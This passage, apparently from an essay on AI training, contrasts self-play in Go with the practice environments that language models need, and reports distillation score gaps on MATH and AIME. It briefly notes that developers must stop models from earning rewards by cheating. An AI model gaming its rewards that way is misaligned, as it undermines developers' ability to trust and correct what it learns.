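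Self-play is also easier to set up than practice in most real tasks. A Go program needs only a copy of itself to play against. A language model learning to use software needs realistic practice environments, and developers have to build these and make sure the model can't earn rewards by cheating. Millidge considers this a more serious bottleneck than finding starting examples. A rival who has copied the learning algorithm would still have to build the environments.

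Finally, a game has a clear winner, so the score over a thousand games between an engine and its copy gives a single measure of how much weaker the copy is. For a distilled language model, the measured gap depends on the test. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model kept 95 per cent of its teacher's score on one mathematics test, MATH, but only 70 per cent on another, AIME.
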